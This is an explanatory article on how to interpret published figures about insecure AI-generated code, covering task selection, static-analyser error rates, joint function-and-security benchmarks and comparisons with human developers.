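The averages are hard to compare across editions because each edition covers different models. The October 2025 update lists 20 models, with an average of 56.6 percent. The ten from OpenAI averaged 61.0 percent, and the other ten averaged 52.2. In July 2026, only two of the 11 models were OpenAI's. With the same share of OpenAI models, the 2025 average would have been 53.8 percent, even if each group's average stayed the same. July's average of 56.3 percent looks like a modest improvement on that adjusted figure, although it looks like stagnation next to the published 56.6.

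The rise to 62 percent in October 2026 needs the same caution. Veracode tested 18 models, up from 11, so some of the increase could come from which companies' models it added. Following one product line avoids part of this problem. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49 percent in October 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73 percent a year later. If the test stayed the same, that is a gain of about 19 tasks, far more than chance would normally produce. This is better evidence of progress than the change in the average, although it covers only one company's models.

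This comparison is possible only because Veracode kept its tasks fixed, which many one-off studies can't offer. The company also explains how it built and scored the tasks, and states that it didn't test other prompts or check whether the code worked. Its October announcement reported good news about AI-written code, even though the company sells tools for finding flaws in that code. According to Vonk, Veracode itself wrote that the headline needed a caveat. Veracode could most improve the series by publishing every model's result on every task, so that readers could compare matched groups of models and calculate the errors themselves.

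### From chosen tasks to "half of all committed code"

In its July 2026 report, Veracode said that AI writes about half of the committed code in teams that use AI coding tools, and that the failure rate "now applies to half a codebase". Veracode gives no source for that share.

In its blog post on the report, Veracode still applied the estimate that AI generates about half of committed code only to organisations that use AI coding tools. The press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), dropped that restriction and said that AI "now generates roughly half of all committed code". A two-page summary, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), made the same claim and added that the "same 44% failure rate applies to half a codebase". The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) put both numbers in its headline on the day of the release.

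The 44 percent is a share of tasks that Veracode chose because they could go wrong, while the half is a share of all code, so multiplying them doesn't show that 22 percent of a typical codebase is insecure. To connect the two numbers, someone would have to measure how often AI-written code involves one of the four choices in the test.

Suppose an AI tool writes 1,000 functions, and 50 of them involve a choice that could introduce one of the four weaknesses Veracode tests for, in the same mix as its tasks. At a failure rate of 44 percent, 22 functions would contain one of those weaknesses, or 2.2 percent of the total. If 300 functions involved such a choice, 132 would be flawed, or 13.2 percent. The counts of 50 and 300 are invented, and Veracode's data can't be used to tell which is more realistic. The share of functions with any weakness would be higher, because the test leaves out many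 others, including the access control failures at the top of OWASP's list.

The word "committed" is also a problem, because Veracode tested raw models. The press release says the results don't cover agents or production environments with "additional tooling, guardrails, or human review". Committed code may have been through all three. Some of the flaws that a raw model writes will have been removed by then, and the 44 percent figure doesn't measure how many.

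## Checking how tasks, code and applications were selected

Most benchmarks of AI-written code use enriched samples, meaning that the researchers, like Veracode, chose tasks that a programmer could easily get wrong. The failure rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers set the share of risky tasks.

Enriching the sample with risky tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks a researcher needs. Suppose that 5 percent of programmers' requests leave room for an insecure answer (an invented share), and that one model gives an insecure answer to 40 percent of those requests and another to 30 percent. To separate the two models by two standard errors, a researcher would need about 180 risky tasks for each. With tasks drawn at random from ordinary work, the failure rates would be 2 and 1.5 percent, and each model would need about 5,500 tasks. Enrichment is even more useful for studying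 rare errors. If only one request in 10,000 invites a particular mistake, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain no such request, but a researcher can write ten.

Enriched tests are therefore an efficient way to compare models and find their weak points, although the models' ranking may change with the mix of tasks. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, appropriately limits the general finding by stating that models frequently output insecure code "under experimental conditions".

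### The Copilot study behind "40 percent"

The method goes back to *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), the New York University study of GitHub Copilot. The researchers started with MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses (CWEs) and prepared three scenarios for each of 18 of them. Each scenario was an unfinished program, "designed such that a naive functional response could contain a CWE". Of the 54 scenarios, 28 came from the examples that accompany CodeQL, the static analyser used to assess most of the results.

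The researchers added 17 versions of a single SQL task and 18 hardware design tasks. They asked Copilot for up to 25 suggestions per scenario and discarded those that wouldn't compile.

| Group of scenarios | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable programs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses from MITRE's list, in Python and C | 54 | 1,084 | 477 | 44.0% |
| Versions of one SQL task, in Python | 17 | 407 | 152 | 37.3% |
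| Hardware designs, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 | 28.3% |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 | 40.6% |

Pearce and colleagues report the overall vulnerable share as 40.73 percent, which would be 688 programs, but the difference is trivial. The mix of tasks matters more, because almost a quarter of the programs attempt the same one, removing an email address from a mailing list. The vulnerable share ranged from none of 18 programs to all 24, depending on the scenario.

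The SQL versions show that an isolated task can leave out code that strongly affects the result. In the basic version, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. When the researchers placed a safe database function above the gap, none of 18 were. When they placed an unsafe one there, 17 of 18 were. Rewording the comments had much smaller effects. So Copilot's failure rate in a real project probably depended heavily on the code already there. A test with little surrounding code could overstate that rate for a well-kept project and understate it for a bad one.

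Pearce and colleagues call their scenarios "artificial" and note that real code is messier. Their method also lowered the measured rate, because they checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted and counted an unfinished suggestion as safe unless it was definitely vulnerable. The 40 percent figure may therefore understate the share of these 1,689 programs that are flawed, though it probably overstates the share in everyday use.

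The seven weaknesses they left out included missing authorisation, where a program never checks whether a user is allowed to do something. They considered this a design fault, which a short scenario can't easily test. Later researchers kept the original approach, and *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of the study.

### Meta's tasks from flawed code

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so Meta automated the work. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, built a static analyser with 189 rules for 50 types of weakness and ran it over open-source code. Each line it flagged became the basis for a test. In some tests, the model continued the code from the ten lines before the flagged one. In others, it followed a written instruction that another model had produced from the flagged passage. The same analyser then checked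 the answers and flagged an average of 30 percent across seven models.

Bhatt and colleagues took their tests from real projects, which they present as a mark of realism, but they included code only if it matched one of the analyser's rules. The original programmers therefore fail every task by construction, so a model's 30 percent failure rate doesn't show that it writes safer code than they do. The sample also misses any weakness the analyser has no rule for, because such a weakness can neither become a task nor count as a failure.

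Flaws in the starting code could also carry over into the prompts, a problem Hariharan and colleagues examined in *Rethinking CyberSecEval* (2024). According to Datta, Aljohani and Do in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), the critique found that some prompts implicitly required insecure code, so a model could pass only by ignoring the request. Other prompts gave hints through comments or the names of variables and functions. Removing the prompts that required insecure code raised the share of secure answers by 10.4 percentage points, and removing the hints raised it by 17.7.

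One sample prompt in Bhatt and colleagues' overview seems to have this fault. It describes ten lines of C as "preceding a call to 'strcpy()'", a function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available. A model that correctly predicts the next line will therefore write the risky call.

Corrections of 10 and 18 points are very large for a test with an average failure rate of 30 percent, although the two may overlap and so shouldn't be added. They don't mean that the models were secure. Datta and colleagues gave five open models the 1,404 prompts in the corrected benchmark, and about 29 percent of first answers still failed. This similar rate doesn't show that the correction had no effect, because the models were different and Datta and colleagues counted anything other than complete code as insecure. The corrected prompts also come from flagged code, so 29 percent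 is still a failure rate on risky tasks.

Experts can catch some faulty prompts before a benchmark is used. *SecCodePLT* (2024) combines experts' work with automatic generation, and in its tests the resulting tasks were more relevant to security than CyberSecEval's.

### Real projects, filtered by a static analyser

Newer benchmarks supply the surrounding code that short tasks lack. Researchers remove part of a real repository (a project's stored code and history) and ask a model to write the missing part. This makes each task more realistic, but the tasks selected can still be atypical.

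Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A.S.E*, began with more than 100,000 CVE entries. They kept flaws in web software that had a traceable fix and came from an active or popular project, leaving about 50,000 candidates. They then ran static analysers and kept the 199 cases where an alert fell on lines the fix had changed. Experts narrowed these to 40, and the team made 80 variants by renaming variables and rearranging the code.

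The analyser step made the tasks dependable because each contained a flaw that a tool could find again. It also removed flaws that tools tend to miss, such as a page that shows one customer another customer's invoices. The final tasks cover four errors: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, command injection (passing an attacker's commands to the operating system) and path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder). A model could do well on all four and still write code that doesn't check who is requesting a record. Because the 120 tasks derive from 40 flaws, they provide less information than 120 unrelated tasks would.

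Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.79, the highest of 26 models. That score combines security with code quality and consistency, so it doesn't mean that 47 percent of the answers were insecure.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealSec-bench*, used alerts to choose both the projects and the tasks. They took a varied group of projects with the same build tool from the 4,000 most popular Java projects on GitHub, ranked these by number of CodeQL alerts and selected 532 "high-risk" projects. A deliberately sensitive scan of the 532 produced over 20,000 possible flaws. The team dropped code that wouldn't build or had no tests, then used an AI model and human engineers to remove false alarms, which left 105 tasks from 30 projects.

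Log injection accounts for 59 of the tasks, or 56.2 percent, while command injection and path traversal have one task each. The overall score therefore mainly measures how well models avoid log injection, which was also the weakness they handled worst in Veracode's July 2026 report. A company that rarely logs users' text would learn little from the overall score.

None of the five models Wang and colleagues tested produced code that both worked and was secure in more than 6 percent of first attempts. The best model passed the functional tests on only 17 of 105 tasks (16.19 percent). Most answers failed because the code didn't work, so it would be wrong to report the result as "94 percent insecure".

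### Files that developers labelled as AI-written

Studying published code avoids the problem of invented tasks, but researchers must first find the AI-written part. Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" and for the names of two other tools. They read the results and kept 733 Python and JavaScript files, 672 of them from Copilot. Static analysers, followed by manual checks, found at least one weakness in 200 files, or 27.3 percent.

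People had chosen to publish these files, and the researchers looked for every kind of weakness. The result is closer to everyday use than a benchmark score, but it covers only developers who said they had used AI. Most of the projects were small and little known, and probably had few reviewers. The researchers also removed answers to simple programming exercises, which they considered less relevant to security. Both facts probably make the rate higher than it would be for all code written with Copilot. However, people who label AI code may also check it more carefully, which would lower the rate.

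The share of files with a weakness also depends on file length, because longer files have more room for one. Half of the files had 74 lines or fewer, but the average was 181, and one file of 1,595 lines contained 22 weaknesses. The 27.3 percent figure for these files therefore isn't comparable with the 40 percent figure for short Copilot programs. When a project's description credited Copilot with all the code, Fu and colleagues counted every line as Copilot's, though people may have written some of it.

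The study had no human baseline, so the 27.3 percent doesn't show whether Copilot's files were more or less secure than human-written files from similar projects. The code dates mainly from 2022 and 2023, so the figure reflects early tools.

Coding agents can now sign their commits, so researchers no longer have to rely on developers' comments to identify AI-generated code. Searching for signatures should produce larger samples, but it misses code copied from a chat window and commits from users who turned the signature off.

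### Scans of "vibe-coded" applications

Security companies have also scanned finished applications, many built and hosted by platforms that generate a program from a written description. Escape's *Methodology* describes an analysis of more than 5,600 public applications from platforms such as Lovable and Base44. The analysis found over 2,000 vulnerabilities, more than 400 exposed secrets (such as passwords and access keys) and 175 cases of exposed personal data. According to *How Researchers Uncovered Vulnerabilities in Vibe-Coded Apps* (2025), a short summary of the work, Escape collected the applications from public sources and by listing web addresses, then used passive tests, which observe a program without attacking it.

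Particle.news' *Audits Expose Widespread Flaws in Vibe‑Coded Apps as Safety Tooling Ramps Up* reported that "roughly one in three" of these applications had a serious flaw. The totals don't support that. There were 2,000 vulnerabilities in 5,600 applications, an average of 0.36 per application, but some applications may have had several. If the affected applications averaged five each (an invented figure), only 400 applications, or 7 percent, would be affected.

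Escape's measured rate of flaws could be too high or too low. The sample was drawn from public addresses, so it includes abandoned experiments as well as working businesses, which may raise the rate. It excludes applications on private company networks. Escape's passive tests also miss flaws that appear only under attack, which lowers the rate.

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported a larger search by Red Access, an Israeli security company. Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and about 5,000 of them (1.3 percent) contained sensitive corporate data. The search could not include private applications, so the share among everything made with these tools would be lower. But the 380,000 items presumably include many hobby projects with no corporate data to leak, so the share among company applications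 could be much higher.

The cause may have been default settings rather than faulty code. Red Access told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. An application with no coding errors would still expose its data under that default, so the 1.3 percent partly reflects the platforms' default settings and whether users changed them.

Other companies build the applications themselves. In Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher generated over 20,000 web applications with different models and concluded that overall security was improving, though several weaknesses remained very common. This method leaves no doubt that AI wrote the code, but no customer requested, corrected or deployed the applications, so the results depend on one researcher's prompts.

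One of the 28 applications in Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (2026) supplied 238 of the 434 findings, which shows how much a single item can affect the results of a small sample. That application was Gnuboard7, a large publishing system that AI had rewritten to make it more secure. Xint, which sells automated security testing, had models from Anthropic and OpenAI build the other 27. These were small applications, either link shorteners built from a detailed specification or message boards built from the request "make me a simple board".

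Xint named missing limits on resource use, which let an attacker overload a server, as the most common flaw in AI-generated code. It counted 93 of these and 88 failures to check a user's permissions. In the 27 small applications it scanned, resource flaws outnumbered permission failures 71 to 22, but in Gnuboard7, the only large one, permission failures outnumbered resource flaws 66 to 22. If Xint had scanned a second system with the same results as Gnuboard7, permission failures would have come first overall, 154 to 115. The ranking therefore depends on which applications Xint chose to scan. The difference between the two groups suggests that permission errors become more common in large programs, a pattern that short benchmark tasks can't detect, but one large program isn't enough to establish this.

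The report discloses most of this. It calls Gnuboard7 "a real-world contrast, not a population rate" and says its findings are "not exploit-proven". But the download page for *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* describes every finding as "proven exploitable".

SecurityWeek wrote that Gnuboard7 was included to see whether hardening had introduced new vulnerabilities. Checking this would require scanning the program before the AI rewrote it, but Xint's data contains no code from before AI was involved, so some of the 238 flaws may have been there already.

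## Checking how the study decided that code was insecure

When a study reports that 45 percent of programs are insecure, its detection method flagged 45 percent of them. That share includes any false positives and excludes any insecure programs that the method missed. Many published figures, including Veracode's, depend on a single static analyser. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) explains that researchers rely on outside scanners such as CodeQL because security benchmarks often lack tests that can determine whether code is secure, whereas benchmarks of whether code works usually include the tests they need.

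### Correcting an observed rate

A reader who knows how often a detector errs can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of flawed programs that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of sound programs that it leaves alone. The observed rate mixes correct alarms with false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

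true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here are two invented detectors that each flag 450 of 1,000 programs:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Flawed programs it flags | 375 | 225 |
| Sound programs it flags | 75 | 225 |
| Observed rate | 45% | 45% |
| True rate | 62.5% | 25% |

Detector A misses so many flaws that the true rate of insecure code is well above the reported rate, and half of Detector B's alarms are false. A reader who knows only the reported 45 percent can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

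Published evaluations often report precision instead, the share of alarms that are real. Precision depends on how common flaws are. Detector B's precision is 50 percent in this example, but if only 5 percent of programs were flawed, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 285 false ones, a precision of 14 percent. Precision measured on risky test tasks is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary code.

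### Error rates that researchers have measured

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), Dai, Xu and Tao used three static analysers and two general-purpose AI models to judge the same AI-written Python programs, then inspected a random sample by hand. The counts below come from an earlier version of the paper, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025), and add up to 42 programs, although the text gives the sample size as 44. The researchers judged 21 of the 42 to be flawed.

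| Detector | Flawed programs flagged (of 21) | Sound programs flagged (of 21) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 14% | 90% | 12% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 43% | 71% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (AI model) | 20 | 18 | 95% | 14% | 90% |
| Llama3.3-70B (AI model) | 21 | 21 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

So the same programs could be reported as 5 percent insecure or 100 percent insecure. Llama flagged every program, which means its verdicts here are no help in telling secure code from insecure code. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the correction formula would divide by zero.

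The paper's summary makes these errors look smaller by measuring them against all 44 samples. It says the analysers missed 12 to 19 of the 44 and gives the AI models' false positive rate as nearly 50 percent. The analysers missed 57 to 90 percent of the flawed programs, and the AI models flagged 86 and 100 percent of the sound ones.

The estimates are rough because there were only 21 flawed programs. The 95 percent confidence interval for CodeQL's sensitivity runs from about 1 to 30 percent. The error rates also don't carry over to other code. On BigCodeBench, a different set of tasks, CodeQL flagged 1.2 percent of one model's programs, Bearer 34.7 percent and Bandit 25.2 percent. Correcting these with the error rates in the table gives true rates of 13, 43 and 329 percent. The last is impossible, so Bandit's error rates from the 42 programs can't be right for BigCodeBench. A correction needs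 error rates measured on the same kind of code, and few studies provide them.

Dai and colleagues responded by running all three analysers and counting a program as insecure if any of them flagged it. Adding tools finds more flaws but also raises more false alarms. On the 42 programs, this rule would catch between 9 and 14 of the 21 flawed ones and wrongly flag between 6 and 8 of the sound ones, depending on how far the tools' alarms overlap.

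CodeQL raised no false alarms in that sample, but when Wang and colleagues reviewed 89 CodeQL alerts by hand, they found that only 44.9 percent were real. The two studies used different programming languages, and Wang and colleagues had set CodeQL to be more sensitive when collecting flaws for their benchmark, which may explain part of the difference. To judge a result, readers therefore need to know which rules the researchers switched on as well as which tool they used.

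Wang and colleagues then had a panel of AI models re-examine each alert. They report that this raised precision to 81.7 percent and kept 98 percent of the real flaws, although their count of removed false alarms implies a precision closer to 78 percent. The 98 percent covers only flaws that CodeQL had flagged. The study counted code without an alert as secure and did not send it to the panel, so the panel could not catch flaws that CodeQL had missed.

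### Expert reviewers and AI judges

Both of those studies treated human judgement as correct. An expert can consider what a program is for and who will run it, but experts may reasonably disagree. For example, Dai and colleagues say CodeQL missed a command injection flaw in a function that runs a backup script supplied by the caller. They counted this as a flaw because the function doesn't check the script for malicious commands. However, the task was to run the script, and the danger depends on who can choose it, so another reviewer might not have called the function insecure.

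Experts can also agree on a flaw but label it differently. Appen's *Security Benchmark* gives the example of server-side template injection, in which a web application runs an attacker's text as part of a page template. A senior researcher could correctly file the same flaw under CWE-94 or CWE-1336. A study that accepts only one CWE number would count the other answer as a miss.

AI judges are cheaper than experts, but they can flag flaws that aren't there. For example, Qwen2.5-72B flagged a leak through logging in a program that did no logging. Using several judges helps. Patir and colleagues had two AI models check whether programs followed secure coding rules, and used a further AI check where the two disagreed. The combined verdicts had a precision of 79.8 percent when measured against a human annotator, compared with 69.0 and 74.7 percent for the two models separately. CodeRabbit's AI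 reviewer, which judged the 470 pull requests in the company's study, also needs to be checked against a human annotator.

Searching a whole application costs more than judging a single function. *DeepsecBench*, from the web hosting company Vercel, tests how well AI models find flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, scoring 35.58 on a measure that combines recall (also called sensitivity) and precision. Its run cost $55.98 and took 3 hours and 39 minutes.

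| Detection method | What it tends to miss | What it tends to flag wrongly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Flaws its rules don't cover, or that span several files | Risky-looking code that no outsider can reach | Low, because it doesn't need to run the program |
| Exploit test | Attacks that nobody wrote | Little, though a badly written test can fail a safe program | High at first, because someone must write the attacks and get each program running |
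| Expert review | Flaws that a hurried reader overlooks | Code that is dangerous only under the reviewer's assumptions | High for every program |
| AI judge | Varies with the model and its instructions | Flaws that aren't in the code | Low for a function, higher for an application |

### When a detector errs differently on AI and human code

An imperfect detector also distorts comparisons. Suppose that 20 percent of AI-written programs and 10 percent of human-written ones are flawed, and that in both groups the detector catches 80 percent of the flawed programs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. It will flag 24 percent of the AI programs and 17 percent of the human ones. The study will then report a ratio of about 1.4 instead of the true ratio of 2, because false alarms make up a larger share of the human figure.

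If the detector's error rates differ between AI and human code, a study can find a gap where none exists. Suppose that 30 percent of the programs in each group are flawed, and that the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound programs in both groups. If it catches 80 percent of the flawed AI programs but only 50 percent of the flawed human ones, the study will report that 31 percent of AI programs and 22 percent of human programs are flawed.

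An analyser can trace user input through one short function more easily than through a large project, so it may find more of the flaws in a model's self-contained answers than in code from a mature product. It can also be biased against the product's code. If the team wrote its own function for cleaning user input, an analyser that doesn't recognise the function will raise false alarms. Researchers can test for both problems by checking a random sample from each group by hand, including programs in which the analyser found no flaws.

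### Security gains that came from broken programs

Dai and colleagues mainly aimed to re-examine four techniques for making models write safer code. SVEN and SafeCoder train a model on flawed and corrected examples. CodeGuard+ steers the model's output as it generates code, and PromSec keeps revising the prompt until a scanner finds nothing wrong. Earlier evaluations had typically used CodeQL to measure security on one set of tasks and had tested functionality on another. Dai and colleagues measured both on the same programs, using three analysers and more than 2,300 tasks.

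With GPT-3.5-Turbo, its default model, PromSec raised the share of programs that passed Bandit from 75 to 85 percent on the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. But the number of programs that worked fell from about 579 to 361, and the number that both worked and passed all three analysers fell from about 367 to 279.

The researchers also inspected programs by another model, DeepSeek-Coder, to find out what had gone wrong. In 183 cases, one of the techniques had turned a working but flawed program into one that passed the analysers but no longer worked. In about 143 of these (78 percent), the technique had removed the risky code. One program kept only its import lines and the function's declaration, so the analysers had nothing to flag.

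The choice of analyser could reverse the result. For two models, PromSec improved security when measured with Bandit but worsened it when measured with Bearer. PromSec uses tools such as Bandit to decide when to stop revising, so a good Bandit score is weak evidence that PromSec works.

CodeGuard+ did improve the joint results for two of the models, although Dai and colleagues gave it an advantage by specifying which weaknesses the analysers had found in the original answers. PromSec's effect on GPT-4o was small enough to be due to chance. The study used small or older models to match the earlier research, so its percentages don't describe current models. But it does show that a published gain in security may disappear once broken programs no longer count as secure.

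Requiring a program to pass every test may be too strict, since a developer can often repair code that is nearly right. Dai and colleagues therefore also used a score that gives programs with no detected flaw partial credit for passing some of the tests, such as 0.38 points out of 1 for passing half. On this measure, PromSec lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's average from 0.4445 to 0.3810. Dai and colleagues report this as a 28 percent drop, but it is 14 percent. Under the stricter rule, the drop was 24 percent.

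### Running ordinary tests and attacks on the same program

*DualGauge* (2025) argues that code must both work and be secure, so a security fix that breaks a required function is not a valid solution. Two benchmarks, CWEval and BaxBench, apply this standard by running functional and security tests on each program.

CWEval has 119 short tasks in five programming languages. One set of tests checks whether the program works, and another checks whether it is secure. *BaxBench* (2025) runs both kinds of test on whole web applications. In one example, the model must build an online calculator. The test software starts the application and sends it `3 + 4 - 2`, which should return 5. It then sends `10**10**10`, a calculation large enough to tie up the server. It also sends a print command to see whether the application will run a user's text as code. The benchmark combines 28 applications with 14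 web frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks.

Patir and colleagues used both benchmarks to compare ways of getting a model to write safer code. The table shows their CWEval results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, converted to numbers of programs. The last column shows what a study would report if it counted every broken program as secure.

| Method | Working | Working and secure | Secure among working programs | Secure among all, counting broken as secure |
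|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 101 | 72 | 71% | 76% |
| Security reminder in the prompt | 98 | 86 | 88% | 90% |
| Model criticises and revises its answer | 71 | 68 | 96% | 97% |
| Codex agent | 115 | 109 | 95% | 95% |

Self-criticism ranks first in both percentage columns but produced the fewest usable programs. Qwen2.5-14B, the other model tested with this method, avoided an attack in one task by replacing `ls -l` with another way of listing files, but the program then didn't produce the required output. In another task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to a different form of encryption that the rest of the task couldn't decrypt. Patir and colleagues call the encryption change security-conscious, so a failed functional test doesn't always mean the model made a bad choice.

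The share of all tasks that end in working, secure code best measures how much usable code a method produces. A developer deciding how far to trust code that has passed its ordinary tests needs to know the share of working programs that are secure. With a plain prompt, 29 of the 101 working programs were still open to attack.

The share of working programs that are secure is harder to compare between methods, because each method produces working programs for a different set of tasks. If a method succeeds only on the easiest tasks, its working programs may be more secure just because those tasks are easier. The number of working programs can also be small. On BaxBench, a security-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B raised the share from 30 to 46 percent, but the counts were 15 of 50 working applications before and 18 of 39 after.

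Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* shows how the choice between these measures can change a ranking. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running GPT-5.5, scored 84.9 percent for function and 24.0 percent for security. Codex, with the same model, scored 62.6 and 22.4 percent. If the security score counts only solutions that also work, about 28 percent of Cursor's working solutions were secure, compared with about 36 percent of Codex's. Codex would then rank above Cursor on the security of working solutions, although Cursor had the higher security score.

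Any faults in the tests also affect joint scores. In Patir and colleagues' results, none of the nine combinations of model and method produced a working BaxBench application in Rust. The Codex agent also scored zero in Ruby, although the same model without the agent produced working applications for 32 percent of the Ruby tasks. Missing evaluations counted as failures, so some of these zeros may reflect problems with the test set-up. Dai and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their second set of tasks, for which an AI model had written the functional tests. GPT-4o passed only 8.7 percent of those tasks, so its joint score of 4 percent does not mean that 96 percent of its programs were insecure.

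### Code that follows a security rule and is still exploitable

Patir and colleagues also tested whether working programs that followed the relevant secure coding rules resisted attack. Their AI judges checked for the defence each rule required, and the exploit tests showed whether that defence worked.

In one CWEval task, a program had to put a user's text in a header, one of the lines of information that a web server sends along with a page. Unless the program rejects or removes line breaks in the text, an attacker can use them to add more headers. Code from SafeCoder, a model trained for security, did check the text, as the rule on checking input requires, but only to confirm that it was valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for characters. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the attack succeeded.

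The judges found the expected defence in 287 cases where the attack still worked, and didn't find it in 1,100 cases where the attack failed. Many programs in the larger group had a different defence, such as one built into the web framework. The exact numbers are uncertain because both groups include the judges' mistakes. For example, if a judge wrongly credits an exploitable program with a defence, that program is counted among the 287. Even so, the header example shows that code can pass a checklist and still be open to attack, so checking only for approved defences is a poor substitute for running the attack.

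### Attacks that nobody tried

A successful exploit is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed one rules out only that attack. For example, a calculator application that blocks the word "print" but runs any other command would pass a test that tries only a print command. An attacker could still take it over with a different command.

Even a whole benchmark covers few types of weakness. CWEval tests for 31 of the 968 entries in the CWE dictionary, and BaxBench tests for 13. Many of the others could never occur in these tasks, but Patir and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss some vulnerabilities.

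So if the functional tests are fair, a joint score is an upper limit on the share of programs that work and are secure. If, to use an invented figure, one in ten of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's 72 successes with a plain prompt had a flaw that no test covered, the true share would be about 54 percent instead of 60.5.

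## Comparing AI-written code with human-written code

A flaw rate for AI-written code, however accurate, doesn't show whether using AI adds risk unless it is compared with how often people make the same mistakes on the same work. In Veracode's July 2026 report, for example, models failed 17 percent of the SQL injection tasks and 85 percent of the cross-site scripting tasks. That gap alone doesn't show that cross-site scripting is a special weakness of AI, because developers working without AI had a similar gap in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked developers to build a small web application. Of the 47 who produced a working one without AI, 21 percent left it open to SQL injection and 79 percent to cross-site scripting.

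The tasks were different, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't measure how much risk AI adds. But people evidently also find cross-site scripting harder to avoid, which a test of models alone could not have shown.

A human baseline must also use the same unit as the AI figure. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) contrasted the finding that 40 percent of Copilot's programs were vulnerable with a figure from Synopsys, a software company, that 81 percent of 2,049 codebases contained a vulnerability. They rightly used the contrast to argue for a direct comparison, since one percentage counts programs and the other counts whole codebases. If only one function in 1,000 were flawed, a codebase of 1,660 functions would still have an 81 percent chance of containing at least one flaw.

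*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) sets out conditions for a fair comparison. People and models should get the same instructions and software environment, researchers should compare the models with people of suitable experience, and code should pass functional tests before anyone assesses its security. Most earlier comparisons do not meet all these conditions. Licorish and colleagues, for instance, used the same 72 tasks for human and AI code, but one person wrote all the human answers.

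### Rate and volume

The number of flaws a team produces is the amount of code it writes multiplied by the flaws per unit of code. AI can change either, and a study that reports only the total can't show which one changed.

For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers each write two pieces of Java code, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. The harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Without Copilot, 10 of 22 developers got it working, and with Copilot 20 of 22 did. None of the programs was fully secure, so the share of insecure programs was 100 percent in both groups, but Copilot doubled the number of programs that worked and were insecure.

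A developer deciding how to write a particular function needs to know the rate of flaws, while a security team that has to fix everything its colleagues produce needs to know the total number. The extra programs written with AI also have some value, which a count of flaws doesn't measure.

AI doesn't always increase the volume of code. Egli and Balebako cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools.

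### Two early experiments with different conclusions

Two experiments from 2022 are still the usual sources for claims about how AI affects the security of developers' code. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code. Writers often conflate this Stanford study with the 40 to 45 percent figures. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Lost at C* that an assistant introduced no new security risks.

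| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, mostly students: 33 with AI, 14 without | 58, nearly all students: 29 with AI, 29 without |
| AI tool | OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, in a separate window | OpenAI's code-cushman-001, suggesting code in the editor |
| Work | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Eleven functions of one program in C |
| Time allowed | Two hours, under observation | Two weeks, unsupervised |
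| Main measure | Share of answers that graders rated secure | Severe flaws per line of code |
| Statistical question | Do the groups differ? | Is the AI group's flaw rate at most 10 percent higher? |

In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, the AI group had a lower share of secure answers than the control group on four of the five tasks. The shares were 21 against 43 percent for encrypting a message, 3 against 21 percent for signing one, 12 against 29 percent for limiting file access to one folder, and 36 against 50 percent for adding a record to a database. On the fifth task, formatting a number in C, the AI group did slightly better, at 21 against 14 percent.

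These percentages come from so few people that each member of the control group accounts for 7 percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the AI group's odds of writing a secure answer were about half the control group's (odds ratio 0.53, 95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 1.02). The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Encryption had the lowest p-value of the individual tasks, 0.018, but the researchers' correction for running several tests required a value below 0.01.

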